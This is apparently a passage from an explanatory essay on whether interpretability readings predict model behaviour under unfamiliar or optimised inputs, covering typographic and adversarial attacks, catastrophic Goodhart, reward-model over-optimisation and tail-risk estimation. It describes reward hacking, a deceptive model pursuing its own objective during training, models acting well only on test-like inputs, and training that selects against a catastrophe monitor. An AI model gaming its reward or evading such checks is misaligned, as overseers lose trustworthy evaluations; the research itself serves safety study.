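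The method depends on a fairly good account of how the model solves the task, which researchers usually have to propose themselves. It also requires running the model on the new question, so researchers can use it to detect that an answer is probably wrong but not to predict the answer beforehand.

### How far the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. Taken literally, this conflicts with the bracket models, where a head could indicate the nesting rule while working against that rule.

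Most of the conflict disappears because the groups were trying to distinguish different things. A sign-matching head can reveal which rule a model has learned, much as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, and this is useful for comparing many models. Huang and colleagues had to predict which questions one model would answer correctly. A feature that stays the same from question to question can't do this, however much it reveals about the model in general.

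The evidence is still mixed on how far a causal role found on familiar inputs carries over to new ones. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.24 suggests it may not carry over well, while Huang and colleagues found their directions with familiar questions and used them successfully on changed ones. But counterfactual simulation repeats the causal test for every new question, so it doesn't depend on the variable keeping the same role.

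Huang and colleagues also found that a feature can have a causal role without being useful for prediction. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be correct. The researchers suggest that the model computes these activations easily even when it goes on to make a mistake.

### Readings that predicted a particular mistake

A more modest goal is to predict that a certain change to the input will cause a certain mistake. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP, such as one for Spider-Man, that respond both to pictures of something and to its written name. If CLIP treats the word "iPod" much like a picture of an iPod, writing the word on another object should make CLIP more likely to label that object an iPod.

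HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes the researchers' report that CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod after they put an "iPod" label on it. They called this a typographic attack.

It is unclear how much the units contributed to the prediction. Goh and colleagues credit the idea to Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, which someone could have discovered from its answers alone. The units do help to explain the mistake. OpenAI's announcement, also called *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), reports that images of text often control how strongly the units respond. A description of a unit that mentioned only pictures of iPods would have missed the text that made the attack work.

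*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes similar units in a transformer that writes captions for images, and reports that changing their activations can remove a concept from the caption. These units therefore affect the model's output, but this doesn't establish that a written label would make the model caption an image wrongly.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted a less obvious mistake. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text in pieces of varying length and isn't told how many characters each contains. They found that some attention heads help count the characters since the last line break, while others compare this count with the width of the earlier lines. The model then combines the remaining space with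 the length of the next word.

In the main example, the limit was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would have brought the line to 51 characters. The model assigned a 79% probability to a line break.

The researchers then looked at what the important heads did in other kinds of text. Some of them normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In files that list changes to computer code, these heads instead attended to "@@", a marker after which it may make sense to start counting again. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inserted "@@" in the passage about aluminium, without changing the length of the line. As they predicted, this drew some of the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new one.

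They also tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that had a large effect mostly resembled computer code or punctuation used to separate items. Sequences that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

This is strong evidence for the account of the mechanism, because few people would guess from the model's ordinary behaviour that "@@" could make it misjudge the length of a line. But the researchers made the prediction only after studying the heads in more than one kind of text. If they had studied only prose, "attends to the previous line break" would have seemed accurate, and they would have had no reason to expect the problem. The account also covers only one small skill, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind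 of analysis takes researchers a lot of time.

### Three tools that gave no advantage over the transcript

Researchers can't study every behaviour in this much detail, so they also use general tools that describe a model's activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt.

A system called CHIVE collects examples by running a model 30 times on each prompt and having a second model pick out unexpected behaviour in the responses. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. For example, Google's Gemma made a mistake in code that generated random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled it, which predicts that renaming them will prevent the mistake.

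In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also make five calls to one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. All three had helped investigators examine specially fine-tuned models in earlier tests.

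None of the tools improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor, and Karvonen and colleagues couldn't change it by adjusting the tools or encouraging better use of them.

The tools were sometimes informative. For the random-number mistake, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other descriptions left out what mattered or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An accurate list of what a model represents doesn't establish which of those things its behaviour depends on.

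Karvonen and colleagues give reasons for caution about their result. Anyone who can run the model could test an edit directly, but people often use these tools where no such test is possible. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations inside the model.

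People also use the tools to learn what a model believed, rather than what would have changed its behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues note that claims about the former often imply claims about the latter. For example, if a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass its permissions, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

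Editing a prompt also makes an input only mildly unfamiliar. A function with renamed parameters is still ordinary code, and the model has probably seen plenty of similar code in training. The tools might do worse on stranger inputs, as Karmacharya and colleagues' feature labels did. But the transcript might also be less useful for predicting behaviour on those inputs, so the tools could help more.

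Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained two models to predict the outcomes of CHIVE's experiments on the models' own behaviour. Both became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, although the training data contained no prompts with hints.

### When outputs drift towards a constant

Some predictions about strange inputs don't require any reading of the network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore the input, which is the value of c that minimises

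(1/N) × Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. For a tree detector trained on photographs of which 5% contain trees, the best constant answer is a 5% probability of a tree.

Suppose a tree detector's score is a + b, where a depends on the picture and b is a constant learned in training. If b is −2.94, the detector gives a picture with a = 0 a 5% probability of containing a tree. A familiar tree with a = 7 gets about 98%, and a familiar wall with a = −4 gets about 0.1%. Kang and colleagues found that activations from unfamiliar inputs tend to match the learned weights less well, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. If this shrinks a to a tenth of its usual size, an unfamiliar tree gets about 10% and an unfamiliar wall about 3%.

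This trend appeared in eight datasets, which covered images and text, and with three different penalties. The changes included blurred or noisy pictures, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by new groups of users.

The drift can make a system more cautious if its designers plan for it. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer in a task with ten categories. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. Without looking at the picture, the expected reward for choosing any category is

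0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so the best choice is to decline. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier continued to choose a category, because its training had never made declining the best answer.

Kang and colleagues don't yet know when this drift is reliable. It is a tendency across many inputs, so the network can still give a confident answer to any one of them. The drift is also unlikely when an unfamiliar input contains a strong trigger. For instance, a detector that responds to greenness will still give a green car a high score.

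Kang and colleagues found an example of this in a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised the estimates and moved them further from it. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, someone who knew this would have predicted the errors on the noisy photographs better than someone who expected the estimates to drift towards the constant.

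Another exception involved handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to mislead a classifier. These inputs were less like the training data than ordinary digits, yet they produced stronger activations and moved the outputs away from the constant. This may be because altering the digits made their activations match the network's weights more closely.

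## What happens when inputs are chosen to satisfy the detector?

Kang and colleagues tried two kinds of unfamiliar input, blurred photographs and altered digits. The blurred photographs came from a different population, but somebody made the altered digits by searching for changes that would mislead a classifier. A tree detector can be misled in the same way whenever people choose inputs by its score. They might run it on a million pictures and keep the one with the highest score, or have an optimiser draw a picture that scores higher still.

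Selecting inputs for high scores quickly weakens the earlier limit on disagreement, w times e. Suppose we draw N pictures from P and keep the one with the highest score. Any given picture is at most N times as likely to be selected this way as in a single draw, so w is at most N. If the detector and the reading disagree on 1% of P, they disagree on at most 5% of selected pictures when N is 5, but when N is 100 the limit is 100%.

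The harm from choosing inputs by their score depends on which mistakes score highly. Suppose one picture in a million shows a green car that a tree detector scores above every tree. A random sample of 1,000 pictures has a 0.1% chance of including such a car, but the highest-scoring picture out of a million has a 63% chance of showing one.

### Why a score of 4 can mean a quality of 2

Let q be how well an input really fits the reading, let e be the detector's error, and let the score be s = q + e. Suppose q and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Then the expected quality of an input with score s is

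E[q | s] = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

If quality and error have equal variances, an input selected for its score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. They then have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score on average. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the expected quality is 0.8. The input with the highest score is still the best choice, since a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

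That changes when errors are rare but huge. For example, q could have the same distribution as before, with a variance of 1, while e is 10 for one input in 1,000 and zero for the rest, regardless of quality.

| Score required | Share of selected inputs with the large error | Average quality of selected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| Above 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| Above 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
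| Above 4 | 97% | 0.13 |
| Above 5 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Requiring a score above 2 works well, but requiring one above 5 is no better than choosing at random. This is because inputs with quality above 5 are much rarer than inputs with the large error, so almost every input that passes does so because of the error.

In this example, quality would recover if we required scores well above 10, because the error has only one size. It never recovers if there is always a larger error that is not much rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors like this, which they call heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They prove that the average quality of the selected inputs approaches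 that of unselected ones as the required score rises, provided the error is independent of quality and high quality is rare enough compared with large errors. If large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the result depends critically on how quickly discrepancies between the measure and the goal become rarer as they get larger.

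The weak point of these results is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, objects that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in different circumstances. Smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more smiling dummies than people. The greenness detector's mistakes are similar, since it gives its highest scores to pictures that are green all over, few of which show trees.

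Reducing a detector's error on some inputs can make selection work less well. Another comment describes a detector whose error has a variance of 4 for inputs with a quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre inputs with large errors. If the error had the same variance for every input, stronger selection would keep raising the expected quality of the selected inputs.

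Assuming independence also excludes the worst outcomes. By the post's own account, selection in its model cannot make things worse than no selection, and cases where pursuing the measure damages the goal are probably more important.

### Pictures made to fool a classifier

In a 2015 paper, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune described breeding pictures by random mutation, keeping those that raised a classifier's score for a chosen category. Some of the results, called fooling images, looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the classifier labelled them as a particular object with more than 99% confidence. The pictures were made to test the classifier's answer, whereas feature visualisation produces pictures to find out what a unit responds to.

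An adversarial example is made by altering a real photograph too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these changes often exploit patterns that do help predict the category. They altered small photographs of ten kinds of object so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen kind, then labelled it as that kind. A picture of a ship might therefore carry the label "frog", and to a person most of the labels were wrong. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

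The new network could have learned this only from the faint patterns that the alterations added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs. They are triggers that people don't use and that no reading includes. They may also partly explain why a classifier does so well on familiar photographs, in which case high agreement on P is partly due to the features that an attacker exploits.

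In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) examined how such alterations affect individual units. They made ten altered copies of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing the pixels until three classifiers gave an answer that had originally been among the ten least likely. For each unit, they compared the 500 original photographs that activated it most with the 5,000 altered copies that activated it most.

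Unit 147 in the classifier VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads, because the original photographs that activated it most showed them. The altered photographs that activated it most showed various objects, most of which the network now classified as birds. Altered photographs of real birds did not activate it. Other units behaved similarly. The more a unit's top original photographs were limited to a few related categories, the less its top altered photographs resembled them in content, and the more similar the network's classifications of the two sets were.

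Dong and colleagues conclude that these units do not truly detect objects or their parts. They are right if "detects bird heads" means that only bird heads would activate the unit. But an alteration can change the network's answer to "bird" only through the layers in between, so we should expect it to raise the activation of units that contribute to that answer. Similarly, the alteration to the ski resort image that Bau and colleagues studied raised the activation of units for beds and sofas. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how often unit 147 would be wrong about unaltered photographs. The unit may respond both to bird heads and to faint patterns that accompany birds, and one rarely appears without the other unless somebody separates them on purpose.

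The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. Dong and colleagues propose a version that also trains the network to produce similar activations for a photograph and its altered copy. They report that units then respond more consistently to the objects they seem to detect.

Adversarial training has made classifiers more robust, but they can still be fooled. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best classifier correctly labeled about 74% of small photographs after an attack that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The best classifiers correctly labeled nearly all unaltered photographs of this kind. Bartoldson's team estimated that people would correctly label only about 90% of the altered ones, because some no longer clearly show the original object, which makes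 90% the fairer benchmark. These figures are two years old and come from small classifiers, so they are a weak guide to the large models of 2026. They also cover only tiny changes to real photographs, whereas someone making a fooling image can change anything.

### From finding trees to pursuing human values

Wentworth was interested in trees because of a plan that would put a detector under this kind of pressure. In *Alignment By Default*, he reasoned that a system trained to predict the world has to model people, including what they value. If human values have a simple embedding, such as a single neuron or direction in the network, developers might find it and use it as the target for an AI system. Or a second system, trained on feedback about what people want, might come to rely on the embedding without developers having to find it.

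The step from trees to values depends on human values also being a natural abstraction. Wentworth argued that "human" is one, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He estimated a 70% chance that a model would contain human values and a 10–20% chance that it would then act on them, which gives 7–14% when multiplied. He put the chance of the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He was more cautious in the comments, where he remained fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but was much less confident that the values themselves are.

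Hobson replied that a network might well have neurons that correspond roughly to human values on the training data, but so would dopamine levels, the curve of people's lips, presses of a reward button and perhaps the money in people's bank accounts. He wrote that optimising such a signal hard enough would produce the equivalent of "a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces". This is the "green things" objection in a case where more is at stake. A smile detector's output could match whether people are happy in nearly all ordinary scenes, but a system told to maximise that output would search for the easiest way to produce smiles, and making a picture of a smile is much easier than making somebody happy.

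Another reader, Chris Leong, pointed out that a good predictor would also have concepts for what various groups of people say about values. If the feedback consists of what people say, those concepts will fit it better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the plan to fail most of the time even if natural abstractions exist. He also conceded that the plan would fail if the system reached the true optimum of its training objective. It could work only where the system's model of human values remained the best available proxy for that objective.

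Wentworth and Hobson disagreed about whether a network's own concept of human values, once found, would be the right one outside the training data. Wentworth did not claim that a signal fitted to feedback would remain reliable under strong optimisation.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised a problem that would remain even if the concept were perfect. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he distinguished the loss function that developers use to train a model from the objective that the model may learn to pursue. A model can represent what its developers want without pursuing it. Hubinger applied this to natural abstractions in the comments on Wentworth's essay, arguing that a deceptive model still learns the intended concept, but that "it just does so as part of its world model rather than its objective".

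Hubinger thought Wentworth's argument, if anything, supported his own worry, because a model that already has an accurate concept of what its developers want can use that concept to behave well during training for reasons of its own. Wentworth mostly agreed, although he classified deception as a fault in the training objective. So a direction in a network could track human values accurately on every input without letting us predict what the model will try to do.

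### What people would call a tree

In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Leo Gao further distinguishes between the procedure people use to judge by sight whether something is a tree and whether it really is one. A good fake can fool the procedure. Learning the procedure helps a network predict people's behaviour, since it determines what they will say and do. Learning which objects really are trees helps much less when this differs from what people would say.

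The distinction affects the original question because R(x) was defined as the answer a person would give. A detector could agree with that answer on every possible input and still classify a papier-mâché tree as a real one, if the person would too. This hardly matters for ordinary photographs, where convincing fakes are rare. But a system that tries to produce whatever people would judge to be a tree, or a good outcome, has a reason to produce fakes whenever they are easier to make.

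One could instead define a real tree as whatever people would call a tree after enough study of, say, biology. Gao doubts that this is well defined, since people who keep studying may never settle on an answer or may settle on a wrong one. Asking the network for "actual trees" doesn't help either, because somebody still has to connect those words to the right concept inside it. He is more hopeful that the network would have the concept of a real tree anyway, because it may be useful for predicting the world in general. But he expects more capable systems to have concepts less like ours.

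One reader replied that a system trained to cut down trees with a person's approval would have to learn which things in the world are trees. Gao answered that it could also cut down the tree and replace it with a papier-mâché one. Another reader suggested that the human procedure might be good enough for a system that isn't optimising very hard and only helps people build its successor. Gao found this plausible. His argument was about systems far more capable than people.

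### Measured over-optimisation of reward models

Developers already optimise language models against a detector, called a reward model. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a network to predict these preferences. They take a high score from this network to mean that an answer is good, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Since these answers are the reward model's inputs, this training is a search for inputs with high scores.

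To measure how optimising against a reward model goes wrong, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled the training data for a second, proxy reward model, and they optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

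Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how far optimisation can usefully go for a given amount of data. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which is zero if the optimised model chooses answers exactly as the original did and grows as its choices become less typical of the original. Keeping the best of N answers gives a K of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 8.0 for their largest N of 8,192. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

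σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The terms in the minimum reflect limits on search and data. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9, so searching harder brings diminishing gains. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. In the simplified model, the qualities of different answers are unrelated, so the comparisons give no information about the rest, and searching further than the comparisons support adds nothing. The formula therefore explains why the gain levels off, but not why it can fall.

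Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers per question. Each proxy's highest gold score closely followed the predicted √(log M) (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

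The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because a curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990). The experiment also used a model's preferences in place of people's, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model to write new ones. Training could lead a model to write answers that sampling would almost never produce.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined over-optimisation in image generators trained to score highly on reward models, which are learned measures of beauty and of how well a picture matches its description. With many reward models, the generators learned to make pictures that scored highly but contained visible flaws. Combining several reward models helped only partly, presumably because they shared some errors. Adding a small model trained to penalise such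 flaws made the pictures more realistic, though it can only be expected to catch flaws like those it was trained on.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have the heavy tails that would make selection useless. They examined the scores two reward models gave to random text, and the scores one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's scores for the model-written texts were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but its scores for random text were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. A language model that produced this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 units of KL divergence, so it could gain far more in other ways. These results are reassuring about these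 models, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

### Stopping early and retraining on failures

The simplest response is to limit the search. Developers often penalise KL divergence during training, which keeps the language model close to answers like those the reward model was trained on. The results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that the limit on K should grow with log(pM). Ten times as much data would then justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. But p is a simplification that nobody has measured, so developers can use this result to decide how fast to raise the limit but can't work out the starting value from it.

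A limit on KL divergence can also fail completely. If errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average measured reward with almost no divergence, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous error. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published a guarantee based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, limiting this divergence limits the gap between measured and true reward if the two are sufficiently correlated initially. However, the new model can't become vastly more likely than the old one to give any particular answer, so the method is probably useful only when the original model is already capable.

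Developers can also collect human judgments of the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on them, which adds the inputs it had misjudged to its training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Retraining also corrects only the mistakes that people notice, so if they prefer the papier-mâché tree, the reward model will learn to score it higher.

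### Estimating failures without finding them

Some failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million inputs has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But if people use the model 100 million times a day, it will fail about once every ten days. Users may also search harder for failures than the developers did, and a deceptive model might behave well on inputs that look like tests.

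The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of such failures from the network's internals. Suppose a program flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 separate features of the model are all strongly active, and each is strongly active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without finding an input that causes one.

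The result in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is 1%. The proposal includes ways to account for some of the dependence between features. One method describes each layer's activations by their averages and how they vary together, then calculates the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output. Another describes each layer by a set of features chosen to be as independent as possible, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might have no feature for the dangerous cases, because its training data would be unlikely to contain any.

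So far these methods have not outperformed importance sampling, an established technique that tests unusual inputs more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. The researchers remain optimistic, partly because even a rough estimate could distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. A deceptive model would deliberately cause harm in some circumstances, so its probability of failure should be far higher.

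Any such probability also depends on the population of inputs. An estimate for ordinary users doesn't cover somebody who is searching for failures, although the Alignment Research Center suggests treating the searcher's method as a separate population and estimating how often it would succeed. The program that flags catastrophes is also a detector, and the researchers say they don't yet know how to build one that is reasonably likely to catch every catastrophe while almost never flagging a useful model's actions. If developers train a model until the program stops flagging its actions, they are selecting for actions the program doesn't flag, including any catastrophe it fails to recognise.
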